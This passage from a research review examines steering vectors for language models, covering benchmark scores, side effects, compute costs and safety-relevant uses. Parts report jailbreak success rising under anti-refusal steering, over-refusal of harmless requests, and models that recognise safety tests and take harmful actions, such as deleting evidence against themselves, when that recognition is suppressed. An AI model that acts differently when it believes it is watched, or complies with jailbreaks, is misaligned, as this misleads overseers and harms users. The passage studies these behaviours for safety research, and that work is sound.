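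Results depend on which tokens the method edits. On ten concepts with Qwen2.5-32B, editing the whole prompt gave the highest concept grade, 1.58 out of 2, but an overall score of only 0.88, because the responses drifted away from the request. Editing the first four tokens scored 0.94, the last four 1.08, and two at each end 1.16. A vector applied to the whole sequence scored 0.93. These scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from a search over training settings, but editing two tokens at each end also came first on both Gemma models.

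The table shows overall scores on AxBench. The preference rows use SimPO, a preference objective that, like RePS, normalises for length.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Imitation, whole sequence, factor search | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Imitation, whole sequence, joint training | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Imitation, four tokens, joint training | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
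| Preferences, whole sequence, factor search (RePS) | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preferences, whole sequence, joint training | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Preferences, four tokens, joint training | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

The prompt-only vector trained on preferences scores higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-32B but lower on Gemma-2-9B. Its lead on Gemma-2-2B is reliable, but its lead of 0.042 on Qwen2.5-32B is less certain because that test covered only 100 concepts and scores varied a lot between concepts. If the two sets of scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.04.

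Restricting the edit to four tokens raised the score in all six comparisons, by 0.12 to 0.13 on Qwen and by 0.02 to 0.04 on the Gemma models. The Gemma gains could be noise, since repeating the RePS test on Gemma-2-9B with different random splits of the ten instructions gave scores from 0.831 to 0.906. The Gemma results therefore show that editing four tokens is enough, but they are weak evidence that it works better.

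A vector trained to steer the whole sequence must be retrained to work on the prompt alone. For the same concept, the two kinds of vector had cosine similarities below 0.25, and the prompt-only vectors had much larger norms.

### Arithmetic and knowledge under steering

The difference between the two kinds of vector is far larger on tasks unrelated to the concept. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* tested the models on tinyMMLU and tinyGSM8K, short versions of a multiple-choice knowledge test and a test of arithmetic word problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over vectors or prompts for 50 concepts. All the vectors were trained by imitation with joint training.

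| Method | 2B, knowledge | 2B, arithmetic | 9B, knowledge | 9B, arithmetic | 32B, knowledge | 32B, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0 | 79.0 | 74.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 53.7 | 61.0 | 62.1 | 88.6 | 63.8 | 93.4 |
| Whole sequence | 41.5 | 10.7 | 54.2 | 8.6 | 41.1 | 6.6 |
| Whole sequence, half strength | 50.8 | 33.6 | 71.4 | 75.2 | 62.7 | 82.0 |
| Four tokens | 52.9 | 50.5 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |

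On Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-sequence vector lowered arithmetic accuracy by 90.4 percentage points, the prompt-only vector by 18.8 points and prompting by 3.6 points. Preference training gave almost the same arithmetic accuracy as imitation on this model, at 6.9% for the whole sequence and 79.2% for four tokens.

This comparison helps separate faults of the labels from faults of the intervention. Both vectors were trained on the same responses with the same objective, and on the arithmetic problems their outputs expressed the concept about equally strongly, both with a grade of 1.02 out of 2. About 72 of the 90 points must therefore come from editing every token, and recovering them would not require better labels.

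The Gemma results are less clear. On the arithmetic problems, the prompt-only vector's concept grade was 0.51 on the 9B model, against 0.96 for the whole-sequence vector, and 0.33 against 1.18 on the 2B model, so some of the arithmetic accuracy it preserved reflects weaker steering. It also did little to preserve knowledge accuracy on the 9B model, where editing four tokens lowered accuracy by 18.6 points and editing all of them lowered it by 19.8.

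Changes in attention may explain why arithmetic suffers most, since a model that can't attend to the quantities in a word problem will get it wrong. The experimenters compared attention in Gemma-2-2B with and without steering, using one concept and the request "How can I make a cake?" With the whole-sequence vector, tokens attended heavily to the start-of-text marker and less to the words of the request and response. In three of the eight attention heads examined, the model almost stopped attending to the request. The prompt-only vector left the usual pattern mostly intact. A single request about cake is weak evidence that attention explains the arithmetic errors.

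The scoring also exaggerates the loss of ability. A model steered with a programming concept sometimes answered a word problem with a correct Python program instead of a number, and the experimenters counted this as wrong. That is a failure for a user who wanted the number, but the model had solved the problem.

Halving the strength of the whole-sequence vector is a simpler remedy, and on the two larger models it preserved more of both abilities than the prompt-only vector did. How much this reduces concept expression on ordinary requests is unclear, because the experimenters tested the halved vectors only for side effects and for resistance to requests that contradict the steering.

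### Robust to countermands or to long inputs

In the test of resistance, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each request to forbid the concept. For example, it changed a request for places to visit in November to exclude anything about the night. The steered model still had to express the concept.

Prompting almost always failed, with an overall score of 0.125 on Qwen2.5-32B. The imitation vector scored 0.914 when it edited the whole sequence, 0.707 when it edited four tokens and 0.149 at half strength. The order was the same on both Gemma models, except that the halved vector scored slightly below prompting on the 2B model. This agrees with the earlier finding that RePS vectors resist prompts meant to override them, but the resistance depends on a strong edit at every token, which also destroys arithmetic.

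This is probably because a prompt-only edit affects the response mainly through attention, where it competes with the words of the request. A whole-sequence edit also changes each response token directly, regardless of the request. The prompt-only vector is therefore a compromise between being hard for users to override and preserving the model's ability to calculate.

Editing only four tokens has another weakness, which appears on long inputs. AxBench's requests average between 13 and 21 tokens, depending on the model, while the arithmetic prompts average about 1,000 because each contains five worked examples. On the arithmetic prompts, the prompt-only imitation vector had a lower overall steering score than the whole-sequence vector on Gemma-2-2B (0.362 against 0.657) and Gemma-2-9B (0.489 against 0.640), but a higher one on Qwen (1.036 against 0.749).

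The Gemma scores fell because the responses lacked the concept, though they stayed on topic, with relevance grades above 1.9 out of 2. On Qwen, the prompt-only vector did about as well as the whole-sequence vector on concept expression and much better on relevance (1.91 against 1.19). Prompting transferred best on all three models, scoring 1.029, 1.333 and 1.472.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the long prompts also cover different subjects from the training requests and contain worked examples whose format the model can copy. Padding ordinary requests with irrelevant text would test length alone.

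### Eleven side effects at once

Yang and colleagues tested prompting, fine-tuning and steering methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B for eleven kinds of side effect. They measured changes in relevance, fluency, knowledge, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, language understanding, easy mathematics, obedience to format instructions, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

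The average loss is the drop in score from the unsteered model to the steered one, as a fraction of each measure's scale, averaged over eleven measures. On the 2B model, all-layer PSR raised the concept grade by 1.20 points with an average loss of 11% of the scale. Increasing the steering factor generally increased side effects along with concept expression.

The average gives all eleven measures equal weight, so it can hide a severe loss on one of them. A method that lowered mathematics accuracy from 100% to zero and left everything else unchanged would score only 0.09. Improvements on one measure also cancel losses on another. A developer who cares about a particular ability should check that measure separately, especially since the methods ranked differently on different measures.

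Methods that train on the model's output balanced concept expression against side effects better than methods that calculate a direction from recorded activations. This fits the argument that training on example responses protects the abilities those responses use. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest that training gives feedback on the steered behaviour, while calculating a direction from activations places no constraint on it.

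Reversing the steering direction can distinguish two sources of side effects. In one test, some weak edits improved unrelated scores, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the improvement. If the edits acted only as a disturbance, both signs should do similar harm. The dependence on sign suggests that the direction contains a property besides the concept. The positive and negative examples may differ in that property, which is a fault in the data, or the model may represent the property and the concept along overlapping directions, which relabelling would not fix.

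### Fewer needless refusals, more successful jailbreaks

Side effects are hardest to avoid in behaviour similar to the target. Goyal and Daumé studied over-refusal, in which a model rejects a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should stop these refusals without making the model answer harmful requests.

They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps related behaviour, in this case refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it also keeps that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, for which they used jailbreaks.

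The training set had 256 examples. The positives were helpful answers to harmless requests, some of which sounded dangerous, and the negatives were refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In a second version, Goyal and Daumé added refusals of truly harmful requests to the positives, so that the labels also covered the behaviour they wanted to protect. They tested four familiar methods and partial orthogonalisation. Partial orthogonalisation calculates one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones. It removes from the first direction whatever it shares with the second, then removes the resulting direction from the activations.

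With the extra labels, four of the five methods clearly increased compliance with harmless requests on all four models, while the fifth, the supervised steering vector, was less reliable. General abilities mostly stayed intact, though the supervised steering vector lowered Qwen's knowledge score from 62% to 33%. Safety scores on plain harmful requests, assigned by a model trained to detect harmful content, changed by −10 to +5 percentage points.

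The results were different for jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, which made 2,500 tests. The table shows the safety score before steering and the change in percentage points under each method.

| Model | Before steering | DiffMean | Linear probe | Supervised vector | ReFT-r1 | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
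| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 | −28 | −30 | −19 | −23 | −25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 60 | −16 | −14 | −5 | −18 | −12 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92 | −15 | −8 | −9 | −11 | −9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60 | −16 | −12 | −16 | −15 | −10 |

Safety fell in all 20 cases. On Llama-3.1-8B, DiffMean increased compliance with harmless requests by 8 points but lowered safety under jailbreaks by 28 points, a poor trade-off for most uses.

A constant steering vector can pass a test on plain harmful requests but fail one on jailbreaks if it reduces the margin by which the model refuses. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero, and steering lowers that score by 2 for every request. A plain harmful request that scores 6 drops to 4, and the model still refuses. If a jailbreak has already lowered the score to 1, steering lowers it to −1, and the model answers.

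The activations look consistent with this. In Qwen-2.5-7B, harmful requests with a jailbreak in front lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A direction that moves activations towards compliance can therefore be enough to make the model comply with the jailbreak requests.

The extra labels made little difference to the results. This suggests that the main fault is in the intervention, because adding one vector to every request can't express a rule such as "comply here, refuse there". The evidence isn't conclusive, because the added refusals contained no jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé mention training or tuning on jailbreaks as a natural remedy but doubt that it would carry over to new attacks.

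### Penalising change instead of listing abilities

Labelling every ability that steering should preserve is hopeless, so an alternative is to penalise change in general. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, do this for edits made just before the model scores its vocabulary, where the effect on each token's probability follows from a formula. Their method, MISVO, finds a separate vector u for each position in the response by maximising

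expected reward − λ × ½ Σ uᵀFu

A separate program computes the reward by grading finished responses, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The matrix F is defined so that uᵀFu equals the variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by the model's probabilities.

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 50%. An edit that raises both scores by 0.5 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the penalty is zero. An edit that raises one score by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%. The variance of the score changes is 0.25, and the penalty is half that, 0.125. The penalty approximates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is 0.111 here. The approximation gets worse as edits get larger. A penalty on the length of u would instead penalize any long edit, including one that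 has no effect on the output.

Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on 500 prompts from a human preference dataset, using four models with 1.2 to 14 billion parameters, and on 120 programming problems, using the three smallest models. MISVO had the highest average reward in five of the seven settings and tied with Best-of-N in a sixth. Best-of-N samples the same number of responses from the unsteered model and keeps the best one.

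A well-chosen penalty can remove most of the change that steering makes to a model's outputs without lowering the reward, at least on one small model. On 100 prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, steering without a penalty reached a reward of 9.31 with a KL divergence of 162.2 from the original model, summed over the response. With its penalty, MISVO reached 9.60 with a divergence of 47.5. Penalising the length of the vectors instead kept the divergence to 0.92, but the reward was 8.39, below the 8.89 from Best-of-N.

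These results don't carry over directly to vectors learned from concept labels. MISVO needs a reward for every response and generates 256 or more responses per prompt. On the preference task, the same reward model guided the search and graded the outcome. The experiments measured repetition and similarity to the prompt, but not knowledge or safety.

For unusual concepts, a general penalty would also oppose the wanted change, the objection that led to RePS. The penalty could be applied only to requests where the concept should stay absent, but someone would then have to identify those requests. AxBench's labels don't identify them, because they mark the concept as wanted everywhere.

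### Other languages and unfamiliar requests

A steering vector that works on average may still fail on particular inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues traced part of this unevenness to spurious biases. Later experiments clarify which changes to the input cause failures and what those failures look like.

Yang and colleagues chose one steering factor per method on English requests, then applied the same vectors to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish versions of those requests. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B. Gains and losses are in points out of 2, relative to the unsteered model in the same language. The last column gives the overall score's improvement in the other four languages as a percentage of its improvement in English.

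| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, other languages | Relevance loss, English | Relevance loss, other languages | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| PSR, all layers | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 1.09 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 79% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 66% |
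| RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 57% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

The concept transfers almost perfectly, but the rest of the response strays further from the request and, for the single vectors, becomes less fluent. A test that checked only for the concept would have missed these problems.

The vectors may work less well in other languages because an edit strength that suits English is too strong for languages the model handles less well. Choosing the factor again for each language would test this without new labels. A less likely cause is that the vectors also learned to push towards English, since all the training responses are in English. That can't be the whole explanation, because DiffMean subtracts one set of English responses from another, which should cancel the language, and it still kept less than half of its improvement.

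More flexible edits can also fail on new requests because they can memorise a small training set. In a test described in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, a rank-1 ReFT intervention trained on the 72 responses for a concept steered Gemma-2-2B on the training requests but not on new ones. The intervention's strength depends on the activation, so unlike a constant vector, it can respond to features of those particular requests. Training on more varied examples would be a reasonable remedy.

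Reliability also varies between concepts. On AxBench, the standard deviation of the overall score across concepts was 0.32 to 0.40 for jointly trained vectors and 0.23 to 0.24 for prompting. Of the ten concepts on which the prompt-only imitation vector did worst on Gemma-2-2B, eight were about code, such as end-of-comment markers and underscores in variable names, and two were about mathematics. Seven of the ten scored zero overall.

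The zero scores may result from the mismatch between specialised training requests and general test requests, or the vector may be unable to place a marker at one point in a text, as with SteerEval's exact wordings. Retraining the vectors for these ten concepts on general requests would distinguish between these explanations. If the scores stayed at zero, the training examples would not be the main problem.

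## Use outside benchmarks, and what it costs

In the best-documented uses outside benchmarks, researchers add a steering vector while they train or test a model and remove it before release, so even a vector that ruins the model's arithmetic can be useful.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a mean difference for a character trait such as sycophancy. A person supplies only the trait's name and a short description. From these, a language model writes instructions for and against the trait, along with questions that tend to bring it out. A model then answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.

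*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) follows this recipe. A judge model filters the answers for the intended trait. The model to be steered then reads both sets, and DiffMean uses its activations on the response tokens. Each label still covers a whole response, but the data are cleaner than AxBench's because a judge has checked the answers and the same process produces both sets.

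The negative set can show normal behaviour instead of the opposite trait. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), the negative instruction is to be helpful, so the vector points from normal behaviour to the trait.

The recipe scales easily. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applied it to 53 traits, with 40 questions for each. But it works only if a prompt can produce the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors from a model at successive stages of training, but extraction failed at some stages because the model's answers were incoherent or didn't express the persona.

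A finished vector can be used to monitor a trait by taking the vector's dot product with the activations. It can also be used to steer a trained model, but in Heyman and Vandeputte's persona test, models steered with one-layer vectors of this kind expressed the traits far less strongly than prompted models did.

### Adding a trait to keep it out

Steering can also add an unwanted trait during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning it. If a developer's training data contain malicious answers, ordinary training makes those answers more likely, partly by pushing activations towards "evil". Preventative steering adds the evil vector to every token's activation during training and removes it afterwards. If the vector already moves the model past the point that best fits the data, training pushes the model in the opposite direction, and that change remains after the vector is removed.

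Grant and colleagues found such a reversal in all six traits they tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reversal can't be the whole explanation, because the defence still worked, though less well, when they removed this part of the training signal.

They fine-tuned the model on two sets of malicious answers, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the results from 0 to 100 for evil. Using the evil vector as a defence cut the score from 34.3 to 1.3 on the milder set and from 91.7 to 33.3 on the harsher one. A random vector of the same length left 98% of the trait in place, so the direction matters. Inoculation prompting, which puts a trait-inducing prompt before the training examples and drops it later, did about as well as the evil vector, scoring 2.0 on the milder set and 31.6 on the harsher one.

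Both defences also block harmless learning. When every malicious training answer was in capital letters, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals. The vector reduced this to 50.8% and the prompts to 54.8%. Stronger settings of either method removed nearly all of the evil but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

These results used a vector strength of 2, which Grant and colleagues chose to match the prompts' effect on capitals. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried strengths of 1 and 5 in other set-ups and found that 5 worked better, so a developer would have to tune the strength here too.

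The vector has a clearer advantage when the model already has the trait. Further training with the vector lowered one model's score from 34.3 to 2.1, while single inoculation prompts lowered the score by only 8.7 points on average.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Models sometimes recognise a safety test and note this in their output. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results overstate how well it will behave in use.

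Anthropic tried to suppress this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes four vectors, each built from a single pair of short prompts. One vector is the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." minus the activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". Anthropic also chose ten SAE features on themes such as fiction and fake content, then steered the model away from each direction at every token.

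The main test used 100 invented scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of cases and never took the harmful action. All the vectors made it mention testing less often. With most vectors, it took the harmful action in 0–5% of cases, and the highest rate was 8–9%. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action in about 11% of cases without steering.

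The effect depended on the scenario. Harmful actions rose from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, several vectors increased misbehaviour, mainly by making the model go along with harmful instructions.

As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features. The random features reduced remarks about testing less than the chosen features did and caused no harmful actions, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the chosen features' results. The control is weaker for the four vectors built from prompt pairs, because Anthropic didn't scale those vectors to the same length. Anthropic also set the steering strengths by trial and error and excluded garbled responses.

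For those four vectors, unrelated pairs of prompts would be a better control. The news site gentic.news describes a replication on GLM-5, an open-weight model, in which vectors from neutral pairs also changed behaviour, sometimes in opposite directions. If that result is right, an increase in misbehaviour from one pair means little until someone compares it with the effects of many neutral pairs.

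Another check is to use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to use type hints (an optional notation in Python code) during evaluation but not in deployment. A steering vector then made the model act during evaluation as it would in deployment. This shows that the approach can work, though in a model trained to have this habit.

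Anthropic has run similar experiments on later models. The newsletter thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing evaluation awareness in that model modestly increased cooperation with misuse but otherwise had limited effects. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering again increased cooperation with misuse, but the steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

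Anthropic also built vectors for emotions, by contrasting activations on stories about characters who feel them. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and vectors for negative ones reduced them. Few people choosing a vector by its name would have expected this, so it is worth testing a vector's effects on behaviour other than the target.

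### A plan for a public product

Those experiments took place in testing, but in June 2026 Anthropic announced a plan to use steering in a public model, Claude Fable 5. According to the announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, certain safeguards would make the model less effective at helping to develop frontier AI. The methods included changing the prompt and applying steering vectors, and users would not be told.

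After heavy criticism, Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours, and affected requests now visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The quoted announcement is evidence that a developer considered steering practical for a public product. It doesn't explain how Anthropic made the vectors, so it doesn't document a product that uses vectors learned from weakly labelled examples.

### The computing cost of a prompt and a vector

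Papers often recommend steering because it takes little computation. In his July 2025 post for Stanford NLP, Zhengxuan Wu objects that the same is true of prompting, since a short prompt adds little computation to a long conversation. His conclusion mostly holds, but his figures need correcting. For a 50-token steering prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the extra computation per generated token is 0.0001% in his text, 0.008% in his table and 0.014% by his formula.

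The formula itself underestimates the cost of attention. Attention stores two lists for each token at each layer, called a key and a value. Wu sets their length at 64 numbers, which looks like the size for a single attention head. Llama-2-7B has the same width as his example, 4,096, and its 32 heads together store 4,096 numbers for each list. His formula also leaves out the feed-forward network. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* includes all the heads and the feed-forward network, which gives

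extra computation per generated token = S(4n + 3H) / (24n² + T(4n + 3H))

where S is the number of tokens in the steering prompt, T the number in the rest of the context, n the model's width and H its number of heads. The last column of the table applies this formula to Llama-2-7B.

| Steering prompt | Context | Wu's table | Wu's formula | All heads and feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
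| 50 tokens | 512 tokens | 0.20% | 0.014% | 0.20% |
| 50 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 0.008% | 0.014% | 0.12% |
| 400 tokens | 512 tokens | 1.56% | 0.11% | 1.6% |
| 400 tokens | 16,384 tokens | 0.06% | 0.11% | 1.0% |

In long contexts, the corrected overhead is about 15 times the figure in Wu's table, but it is still small. The overhead of adding a vector at one layer is far smaller, about 0.00003%.

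A prompt adds much more computation before the first word of the reply, because the model has to process the prompt itself. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports an overhead of 83.57% for a 100-token prompt and a 20-token request, which is roughly the prompt's share of the combined work. The prompt adds about 500% to the work of processing the request alone, and about 68% to the work of a whole exchange with a 128-token reply. But if many requests start with the same prompt, a server can store the prompt's keys and values and reuse them, which cuts the addition to about 0.4%.

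The prompt's share of this memory equals its share of the context. A 400-token prompt therefore takes up 2.4% of the memory for a 16,384-token context, although Stanford NLP's post gives the share as less than 1%. In Llama-2-7B, at two bytes per number, a 100-token prompt needs about 52 megabytes and a steering vector needs 8 kilobytes.

Measured speeds don't always match these operation counts. On Llama-3.3-70B, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) measured about 61 milliseconds per token both with and without steering. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) measured about 15 milliseconds with activation steering and 10 without, and the gap grew when the model handled several requests at once.

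The software hook that inserts the edit may explain the slower result. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) tested three steering methods on a robot-control model that normally takes 127 milliseconds per call. Each method added about 31 milliseconds, which the paper attributes to the hook rather than the arithmetic. Better software should avoid most of this delay. A hook that took 5 milliseconds per token would have slowed the 70-billion-parameter model by 8%, but the measurements for that model differed by only about 1%.

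Edits that depend on the context can also be slower because they may need to be recalculated for every new token. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found that fixed vectors added a negligible delay on two Gemma models. Its own method recalculates the edit for each token, which by the paper's estimate would slow Gemma-2-2B by 25 to 30% even after optimisation.

### Set-up costs and access to activations

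A vector also has to be trained before it can save anything. The labelled examples cost almost nothing, but *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* reports that training one vector on Gemma-2-2B took about 1.5 minutes by imitation and up to 8 minutes with preferences. *Beyond Steering Vector* points out that prompting takes setup too, because AxBench has GPT-4o-mini write each prompt.

In AxBench, searching for a steering factor adds 70 replies per concept, not counting the judge's work. In the Llama-2-7B example above, a vector would save that much computation after about 100 replies if the server reprocessed the prompt each time, or after about 17,000 if it stored the prompt. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to use a vector only if it will serve a great many short exchanges.

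For most people, access matters more than either drawback, because customers of closed models typically can't edit activations. Outsiders couldn't repeat Anthropic's experiments on Claude, so the replication needed a model with downloadable weights.

Anyone without such access has to run an open model to steer it. The tests on Llama-3.3-70B used about 142 gigabytes of memory on four H100 processors, whereas prompting requires only an account with a provider. Providers could offer steering as a setting, but they would have to apply different vectors to different customers' requests on the same processor. The Llama tests handled one request at a time, so they don't show how much overhead this would add.
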